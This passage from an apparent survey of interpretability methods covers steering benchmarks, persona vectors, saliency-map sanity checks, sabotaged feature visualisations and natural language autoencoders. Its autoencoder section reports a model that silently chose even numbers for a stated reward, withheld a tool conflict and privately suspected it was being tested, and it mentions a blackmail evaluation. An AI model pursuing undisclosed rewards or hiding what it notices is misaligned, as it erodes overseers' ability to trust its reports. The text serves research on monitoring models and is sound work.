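Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark to compare steering with prompts and fine-tuning. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, and tried to make the models work each concept into replies to ordinary instructions. A language model graded every reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

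score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The researchers chose each steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well each method detected the concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
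|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly performed best. The table is also strong evidence against assuming that a method that can find a concept in a model can also change the model's behaviour, because the linear probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept but among the worst at making the model produce it. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

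The comparison gives prompts an advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions and a language model wrote the prompts. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because their features had automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues admit often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. One feature in Gemma responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair hardly responded to the word, but at the right strength it produced a coherent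 sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored highly in both roles.

To find output features, one study amplified each feature once on a neutral prompt and checked whether the words associated with it became likely. With the features that failed this check discarded, autoencoder steering scored 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of the larger Gemma model, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. Much of the gain came from other differences in the set-up, since the study's run without the filter already scored 0.293 and 0.387. The filtered scores also cover only the concepts whose features passed, which doesn't help a developer who needs one of the others. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

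In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using the tags people had put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With tags from several of the sites, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA but remained below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is only approximate, because their concepts differed from the original benchmark's and their simpler labels improved prompting too. Removing the check for whether a feature affects the output made surprisingly little difference, which suggests that good labels can account for much of steering's success.

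An autoencoder often splits one concept among several features, and features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for a behaviour tend to steer about equally well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) therefore suggests including these split features when selecting features for steering, and reports that taking only those most strongly correlated with the behaviour is not the best choice.

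Better selection has brought steering closer to fine-tuning, but steering still performs worse than prompting. This supports the working rule of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which is to start with the simplest methods and add complexity only when they fail. Under that rule, steering needs a justification for each behaviour, for example that prompting has already failed.

### Specificity and side effects

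Specificity is the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on the target and the controls. It is easy to calculate for the sign study because the researchers applied the same steering to correct solutions, which can serve as controls. The table gives the share of signs flipped on determinants.

| Model | Minus, faulty solutions | Minus, correct solutions | Plus, correct solutions | Specificity |
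|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39% | 59% | 10% | 0.36 |
| Qwen | 28% | 42% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Llama | 35% | 95% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Mistral | 34% | 63% | 79% | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0.38 |

In Llama, the direction removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong. It flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of the 72 correct plus signs, so it acts on a representation of the minus sign rather than of a mistake. In a related test, copying average activity from correct solutions into faulty ones repaired almost nothing, which is consistent with these layers carrying no separate signal for an error.

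Applying such a vector to every problem would do far more harm than good, because models get most signs right. Gemma made only 218 usable errors in 4,050 attempted determinants. Phi-4's specificity of 0.38 is about as good as Gemma's only because the steering hardly affected Phi-4, so the ratio is misleading without the size of the effect.

Fluency usually degrades first as steering strength increases. Steering Gemma too strongly with the hair feature made it write "hair" over and over. At one layer, Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of the steered outputs because they were extremely short, repetitive or incoherent. In the sign study, full solutions written under strong steering often ended without a readable final answer, so the researchers scored only the sign.

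Fluency limits what steering can do because forcing less likely words into the text makes it less fluent. Shafran and Geva found that, at strengths that kept the text mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words already among the model's top 2.5%. Steering within that range mainly redistributes probability among words that were already likely.

Stronger steering also made replies follow the instruction less well with every steering method in AxBench. At earlier layers, the score for including the concept rose with strength and then fell, so beyond a certain strength, replies got worse at both including the concept and following the instruction.

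The choice of layer affects how many side effects come with a given benefit. Billa measured how much steering changed a model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, then divided the gain in the target's probability by that change. For completing sequences such as days of the week, the ratio in Gemma-2-2B was 1.31 at the recommended late layer and zero at the middle layer. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at the late layer and 0.094 at the middle layer.

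None of these measures would identify a change in the model's unrelated attitudes. A vector meant to make a model more polite might also make it more deferential to authority while its replies remain fluent and relevant. The AxBench judge scores only the intended concept, relevance and fluency. Billa's measure would show that something had changed, but not what. Khan and colleagues left side effects to future research. To detect such a change, a developer would have to ask the model the same questions about unrelated subjects with and without steering, at the intended strength, and compare the answers.

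Jørgensen and Hansen defend steering with autoencoders, but they describe it as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. The damage matters less to a researcher, because if steering with a feature reliably produces the concept it is supposed to represent, that is good evidence that its label is right.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied steering to a language model's character, looking for directions behind traits such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user) and making things up. An automated procedure finds each direction from a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is again a difference in means, and a negative strength suppresses the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Developers might want this because fine-tuning a model for one purpose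 can unintentionally change its character.

Besides testing whether the vectors could change a reply, *Persona vectors* reports that they could be used to monitor changes in the model's character during deployment, and to predict and control shifts in its personality. The researchers also tried using them during training to keep the model from acquiring a bad trait.

AxBench gives good reason not to assume that a vector which accurately detects a behaviour will also control it effectively. A vector that tracks sycophancy accurately can still serve as a warning sign, even if subtracting it harms the model's replies. Before using a persona vector to suppress sycophancy in a product, a developer would want to compare it with instructing the model not to flatter the user, and check that the steered model can still agree with users who are right.

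Another team has combined ten vectors, one for each extreme of each "Big Five" personality dimension. A developer who uses several vectors at once needs to test the side effects of the combination as well as those of each vector.

### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

The best case for acting on located features comes from a much smaller system. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by detecting gender. Nothing in the labels showed that it was meant to detect profession instead.

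They first estimated which autoencoder features most affected the classifier's output and found a circuit of 67 features. They then read the texts on which each feature was active, along with the words it promoted, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women. They set all 55 to zero.

To see whether this had worked, they used a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that ignored gender would be about 50% accurate at predicting it. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

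| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with the balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with the balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced labels from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

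Choosing the features by human judgement worked as well on profession as choosing them using the correct labels, and better on the worst group. After retraining, the classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. Using neurons instead of features worked much less well, and hardly any neurons were interpretable enough for a person to judge.

Marks and colleagues supplied much of the evidence that a finding alone doesn't provide. They chose features by their estimated effect on the output, not only by when they were active, and tested the altered classifier on data where the misleading cue no longer helped. They also compared it with rival methods and with the result ideal data would have given. They didn't report a comparison in which 55 of the circuit's features were removed at random, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the human judgements.

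Damage to the model's other abilities also mattered unusually little here, because the classifier has one job and accuracy on that job covers nearly everything its users care about. A general-purpose assistant may need the same information about gender to translate a sentence or keep track of the characters in a story.

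## What a visualisation lets people predict

Marks and colleagues chose which features to remove from their classifier by reading the texts on which each feature was active and the words it promoted. This display of the model's workings was enough for them to choose a good intervention, and they could then test the result. People who see only the display have to rely on what it lets them predict. Five kinds of display are common.

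| Display | How researchers make it | A prediction someone might draw from it |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Colour each part of an input by its estimated importance to one output | Covering the bird's head will change the answer "bird" |
| Feature visualisation | Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a chosen unit is as active as possible | The unit will respond to photographs that contain this pattern |
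| Feature dashboard | List the texts on which a feature is most active, the words it promotes and a short label | Amplifying the feature will make the model write about what the label describes |
| Circuit graph | Draw features as points and their estimated effects on one another as arrows | Inhibiting one feature will weaken the features it points to |
| Text read-out | Train a language model to describe another model's activity in words | Changing what the text describes will change the model's answer |

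Predicting the effect of a change to the input is easier than predicting the effect of a change to the model. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads can predict that covering the head will make the unit less active, but not what the network will do if somebody removes the unit.

### Saliency maps of random networks

The simplest saliency map is a gradient, which measures for each pixel how much the score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient nearly the same way, but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. GradCAM measures how sensitive the score is to the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

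Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a saliency map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each step. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same however much of the network was random.

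In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Yet for a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

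Some methods fell in between. One multiplies the gradient by the input, so for the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ it gives the map (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the second pixel is part of the black background behind a digit, x₂ is 0 and that part of the map stays at 0 whatever the weight is, so the digit's outline survives any change to the weights. In the photograph test, the positive and negative values in these maps lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but people could still make out the bird. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging such maps by eye.

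Later studies narrowed the finding. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. It used images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the correct map was known in advance. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. So guided backpropagation can produce a correct map, but on an ordinary photograph a viewer can't use it to tell a trained network from an untrained one. The lesion maps that looked alike whatever the disease had a similar weakness.

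Small changes to an image can also alter its saliency map arbitrarily while the network's output stays the same, according to research cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

### How far a reassuring map should move a viewer

Suppose that a network is supposed to recognise birds by their bodies, but might have learned to recognise the branches they sit on. A saliency map highlights the bird. What matters is how often such a map would appear if the network were using the branches. With some invented figures, suppose that a reassuring map appears in 90% of networks that use the right cue and in 85% of those that do not. For a viewer who starts at 50%,

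P(right cue, given the map) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.514

A reassuring map should raise the viewer's probability that the network is good only from 50% to about 51%, because such maps appear in 90% of the good networks and 85% of the bad ones. A worrying map would be more informative. It appears in 10% of the good networks and 15% of the bad ones, so it would lower the probability to 40%.

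Ten reassuring maps would raise the probability that the network is good to 64% if they were independent, but maps made by one method from one network tend to share errors, so the real increase is probably smaller. A different kind of test could be much more informative. If 90% of good networks and 20% of bad ones still identified the bird correctly after it was pasted onto a plain background, one correct answer would raise the probability from 50% to 82%.

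To estimate the 85%, researchers need networks that they know use the wrong cue. Someone who has only the map of one network can't estimate it, however carefully they study the map.

### Guessing the effect of a covered patch

Feature visualisations seem to offer more than saliency maps because they are supposed to isolate what causes a unit to respond. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, so a collection of them may not show which of the two the unit responds to, but a synthetic image might show only an eye.

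In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether visualisations help people predict how changing an image affects a unit's activity. They took units from nine layers of Inception V1, another photograph classifier. For each unit, they chose a photograph that excited it strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. One patch lowered the unit's activity as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

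The study involved 323 online workers and two of the researchers. Each worker saw nine reference images for the unit before answering, except in one group, which saw none. The table shows the workers' average accuracy and that of two simple rules that use no reference images.

| What people saw, or the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic feature visualisations | 67% |
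| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66% to 67% |
| Rule: choose the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose patch covers the plainer area | 63% |

The visualisations improved accuracy by only about 7 percentage points over no images and 4 over a simple rule. They were no better than ordinary photographs. The two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers, so lack of effort or expertise is unlikely to explain the result. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black patterns, but scored near or just above chance on most others.

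The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly what excited the unit. Otherwise the researchers made the task about as easy as they could, choosing photographs that strongly excited the unit and the two most different positions for the patch. Anyone planning an intervention has a harder problem, because they need to know how the unit affects the rest of the network.

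*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports further experiments with people, testing whether better networks have clearer units. Using a larger model, a larger dataset, a different architecture or a different training scheme did not make individual units easier to understand.

### Making a unit show the Mona Lisa

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether somebody could give a unit a false picture without changing what it does on photographs. They built a small circuit from a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. In outline, the new unit A calculates

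A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number, such as 100. Suppose D is 2 and F is 5. On a photograph, the first term is max(0, −98), which is 0, and A is 5, the same as the feather unit. On a synthetic image, the second term is 0 and A is 2, the same as the donut unit. The procedure for making a feature visualisation starts from noise and looks for whatever excites A most, so it ends up drawing a donut. A viewer would conclude that A detects donuts, although on photographs it ignores them.

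The researchers added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, which let them rearrange all of that layer's visualisations or replace them with an arbitrary image such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%. A second method made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy. It added components that stay inactive at ordinary levels of activity but respond to synthetic images, which activate units far more than photographs do.

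Most networks have not been sabotaged, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered Inception V1. They compared the activity caused by the synthetic image for a class with that caused by photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was roughly 0, even though both kinds of image excite the unit for that class at the end. A synthetic image of a cat is therefore a poor guide to which earlier units somebody would have to change to affect the recognition of real cats.

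They also proved a more general limit. A feature visualisation at best shows which input excites a unit most, and perhaps which excites it least. Two units could both rise from 0 to 1 as some property of the image goes from 0 to 1, with one jumping to nearly 1 at the start and the other staying near 0 until the end. They have the same maximum and minimum, so they get the same pictures, but halfway along one is almost fully active and the other almost inactive. A single prediction based on the pictures will therefore be wrong by about half the range for at least one of them. The proof covers neural networks in general, and the limit holds even for functions that only ever increase.

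This result concerns guarantees, so pictures can still help on average, as they did slightly in the patch experiment. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence.

### Dashboards for language models

What activates a feature on a dashboard may likewise differ from what the feature does. Features that look alike on a dashboard can have different effects, as the two features for green showed. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this problem is across thousands of features in four language models.

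In one study, researchers amplified a feature while a model wrote, and did the same with two random features. A language model then read the first feature's label and tried to pick which of the three sets of texts came from amplifying that feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, it succeeded about 49% of the time with labels based on the texts that most activate the feature, and about 57% of the time with labels based on the words the feature promotes. The labels based on promoted words were usually worse at predicting which texts would activate the feature. Combining the two kinds of label gave the best results on both tests. The researchers describe their measure of effects as fairly noisy.

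In one example, a feature was most active on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it promoted the idea of war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature represents phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation would reveal alone. The researchers also compared descriptions of what activates a feature with descriptions of what amplifying it does. Across 100 features, the two descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%.

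An empty dashboard can also mislead, because a feature that seems "dead" when no text in the dataset activates it may still respond to other inputs. The team used descriptions based on output words to find inputs that activated 62% of the seemingly dead features they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers.

A value can predict the output perfectly without affecting it, like unit C in the three-unit network. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why more data of the same kind would not reveal an intervention's effect. They prove that when an intervention moves a model's activity in a direction in which it never varies across the observed prompts, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative, unless researchers already know a good deal about how the model responds.

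Researchers with access to the model can instead use its gradients to predict an ablation's effect. For "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed this, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient had predicted both results closely. Across four models, gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for probes. The probes scored below half partly because they read only the last token and often predicted no change, which counted as a mistake.

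Circuit graphs can draw on the same kind of information. An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular completion. This helps a viewer predict an intervention's effect better than a list of texts that activate the feature does. But the graph describes only one completion, and gradients are reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo, Li and Chen steered at five times a feature's highest observed activity, the result usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half.

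### Turning activity into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a display that anyone can read. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives the residual stream at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original vector. Training rewards the pair for making the difference as small as possible, and the team at Anthropic measured success by

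fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average vector)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the fraction explained is 0.7. The Anthropic team's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true. If a verbaliser wrote "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats, the reconstructor would learn to swap them back, and the score would be perfect. Šekrst and Geld's main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. An early result by Chalnev, who invented the method independently, fits this objection. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*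 (2026), Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which Chalnev took as a sign that the cycle worked and not that the descriptions were good.

Training begins with text from another model, Claude, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. Later in 2026, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested what happens if these guesses are deliberately false. On Qwen2.5-7B, an autoencoder that started from false statements explained 0.68 of the variation, against 0.70 for one that started normally. By the end of training, 99.3% of the claims it made about the text were implausible. The normal autoencoder also made few plausible claims, and their share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

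This was a small model with little training data, and even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. According to the same post, its claims were plausible 64% of the time for general themes, 28% for names and 24% for details. Yet it explained less of the variation (0.61) than the small model did, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the text is accurate.

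The pattern of errors is somewhat reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both are only tendencies, and the team could check them only for claims about the prompt. A claim that the model "suspects a test" cannot be checked against the prompt's text.

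A read-out can also be true without revealing anything about the model's internal activity. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks used to evaluate earlier methods of this kind, a language model could match those methods using the input text alone. The Anthropic team acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably score highly on their own evaluations.

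### What the independent tests add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the read-outs as hypotheses and test them in other ways. One read-out, taken from Opus 4.6 in the middle of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", suggested that the model was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". But "rabbit" could have been the verbaliser's guess, since the first line also mentions a carrot. The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the read-out, changed related words too, converted both versions back into activity, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but this worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

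That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may only have made the model more likely to say that word. Another experiment avoided this problem because its edit named no number. The system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the read-out and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. This is better evidence that the read-out captured something the model uses to choose its answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

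Evidence from outside the model can support a read-out in a way that steering can't. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the read-outs suggested that it had classified the user as a Russian speaker early on. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Read-outs that the verbaliser had invented probably wouldn't have led the team to them.

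In another case, a tool gave the model the wrong answer to a sum, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The read-outs suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the question. The graph could also be wrong, but it comes from a different procedure, so it is unlikely to contain the same fabricated details as the verbaliser's output.

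The hardest claims to check are about whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so the team changed things that should raise or lower it and predicted which way the read-outs would move:

- They compared safety and capability tests with ordinary use. Read-outs mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned one itself. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, from two conversations that were about designing evaluations.
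- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The rate rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

These results support using the read-outs to compare tests, but they don't show that a rate of 20% means a 20% suspicion. In the blackmail test, the read-outs detected less suspicion than the model expressed openly, apparently because the team sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

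Researchers are also trying to make the text more trustworthy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness claim by claim instead of by the overall reconstruction. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training signal so that a description has to fit the whole range of activations compatible with it, which curbed the growth of invented claims in three model families. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method to use several layers and positions, and developed other extensions, including a way to reduce false claims. They also built auditing tasks, such as testing whether a read-out can reveal that a hint misled the model. Scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but longer training could lower scores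 on some auditing tasks.

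## What users and customers can justify without access

Most people who see a visualisation of a model cannot change its weights or activations, but they can still act in other ways. A doctor can ignore a diagnosis, a borrower can dispute a loan refusal, and a company can buy from another supplier. None of these actions depends on whether changing an identified part of the model would change its behaviour, but each needs its own evidence.

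| Action | What the person needs evidence of |
|---|---|
| Rely on an output | The model is usually right in cases like this one |
| Override an output | Another source, such as the person's own judgement, is more likely to be right here |
| Change the input | The change is possible, and the output will improve once its knock-on effects are counted |
| Contest a decision | The decision rests on a wrong fact or an unacceptable reason |
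| Buy or refuse a product | It does better, or worse, than the alternatives in the buyer's own conditions |
| Certify compliance | The required property holds across the whole range of use |

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in different roles can take different actions. Developers can change the training data or the model's behaviour. Engineers who deploy a model can debug its failures in one application if they have explanations of its errors. Clinicians and other experts can check a model's reasoning if the explanation uses the concepts of their field. End users can trust or override an output, or change their own behaviour, and need a reason in ordinary language. Auditors and policymakers can enforce rules, and need summaries of the whole system.

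Many explanations do not fit any of these roles. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a "translation gap" between what people require, such as a language model that never produces unsafe text, and the mechanical changes that would achieve it. In their view, most methods reveal something about a model without specifying who may modify what, and within what limits. A developer might use an explanation to retrain the model, while a doctor who sees the same explanation may want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain it.

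### A clinician with a heat map

Suppose a model reports a probable cancer on a mammogram and a heat map highlights the lesion. The map may be correct but of little use, as Moshkovitz and colleagues explain with a similar case. The radiologist may already have found the lesion, and the map contains nothing about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

To rely on the diagnosis, the radiologist needs to know how often the model is right about patients like this one, which requires past cases with known outcomes. The map adds useful information only if maps tend to look different when the model is wrong, but it doesn't have to reveal the model's mechanism. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that an explanation may not have to be faithful to the model when the user only wants to know whether to rely on an output.

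To override the diagnosis, the radiologist needs a reason to think their own reading is better in this case. If the map highlights a printed label in the corner of the scan, the model may have used something irrelevant, which is a good reason to give its answer less weight. That justifies a second reading or another test, but it is not evidence that the patient is free of cancer.

A hospital deciding whether to show the maps should compare radiologists' decisions with and without them. For example, the model might be right about 88 of 100 scans on which the only question is whether there is a cancer, so that rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one.

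| What radiologists see | Right answers accepted, of 88 | Wrong answers rejected, of 12 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 84 | 7 | 91 |
| The answer and a heat map | 87 | 1 | 88 |

In this example, the map makes radiologists more willing to agree with the model whether or not it is right. They are no more accurate than the model alone and catch only one of its 12 mistakes. If the hospital had asked only whether the map increased the radiologists' confidence, it would have counted the map as a success.

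AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes tests of existing explanation methods in fraud detection and in matching papers to peer reviewers. It reports that in a simplified task with stand-in users, most participants who saw highlighted information believed it helped them, but they made statistically worse decisions. This is one older result from a proxy task, so it doesn't show that highlights harm experts in general. Orgad and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that explanations do not reliably improve performance, and they want tests of people's decisions, speed and reliance on outputs.

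Researchers rarely run such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers on explaining models, all from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% reported testing faithfulness to the model. The classifier matched human answers on 88% of a small sample, so these figures are rough.

In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, about three quarters found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful, but 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either assumed faithfulness or not tested it. People who liked the methods may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the survey shows how easily people can be satisfied with explanations they cannot check.

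### A loan applicant with a list of factors

An applicant who has been refused a loan usually wants to know what to do to get one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show why an accurate explanation of the refusal may not answer that question. In their example, a lender calculates

score = salary + 5 × bank balance − 225,000

and approves the loan if the score reaches zero. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives a score of −25,000.

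A common type of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, describes the smallest change to the applicant's details that would have reversed the decision. Here it could be a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. Both statements are true of the lender's formula, but they treat salary and balance as if each could change alone. Suppose that people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary:

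bank balance = 0.3 × salary + other savings

An extra dollar of salary now adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, or 2.5 in all. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough.

| Applicant | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $75,000 | $25,000 | −25,000 |
| After the suggested change in balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | 0 |
| After the suggested change in salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | 0 |
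| After a $10,000 raise, saving as usual | $85,000 | $28,000 | 0 |

A plain list of factors would be even less helpful. It would put the balance first, because the balance contributes 125,000 points and the salary 75,000. But by the paper's measure, raising the balance by $5,000 takes about twice as much effort as raising the salary by $10,000.

Acting on an explanation can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy to higher ground because, according to an explanation, a higher altitude would raise the predicted yield. Higher ground is also colder, so the prediction may not change. A borrower could have a similar problem, since taking a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment. A lender might give one point for each $1,000 of salary and four for each year in the current job, and approve loans at 100 points. An applicant who earns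 $76,000 after five years in a job has 96 points, and the lender correctly explains that a salary of $80,000 would have been enough. If the applicant then takes a new job at $85,000, they lose all 20 points for length of employment and have only 85.

Karimi and colleagues prove that if any of the applicant's other details depend on the ones named in the explanation, changing only the named ones is not guaranteed to produce the profile it describes. They search through actions instead of profiles. For each action, they calculate how it would affect the applicant's other details and check whether the loan would be approved, then choose the action that works and takes the least effort. They also distinguish details a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only indirectly, such as a credit score, and those a person cannot change, such as race.

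A test on a German credit dataset compared the usual method of recommending changes to applicants with a new one. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as a risky borrower, the usual method recommended waiting six years. The new method recommended waiting one year and asking to borrow $800 less, which was 42% less effort by the test's measure. Across 50 people with unfavourable decisions, the usual recommendations required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another.

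These savings depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on a causal model that they partly estimated from the data. No applicant tried the recommendations. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the details at once, and that the lender's formula stays the same while the applicant acts on the advice. An applicant who wants to rely on such advice should ask the lender to commit to the stated terms for a fixed period.

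Contesting a decision can require much less. If the lender has recorded a balance of $25,000 and the applicant has $30,000, a bank statement is enough to show that the refusal was a mistake. The applicant can use the list of factors to see which facts to check, without knowing how the model combines them.

### What the law gives the applicant

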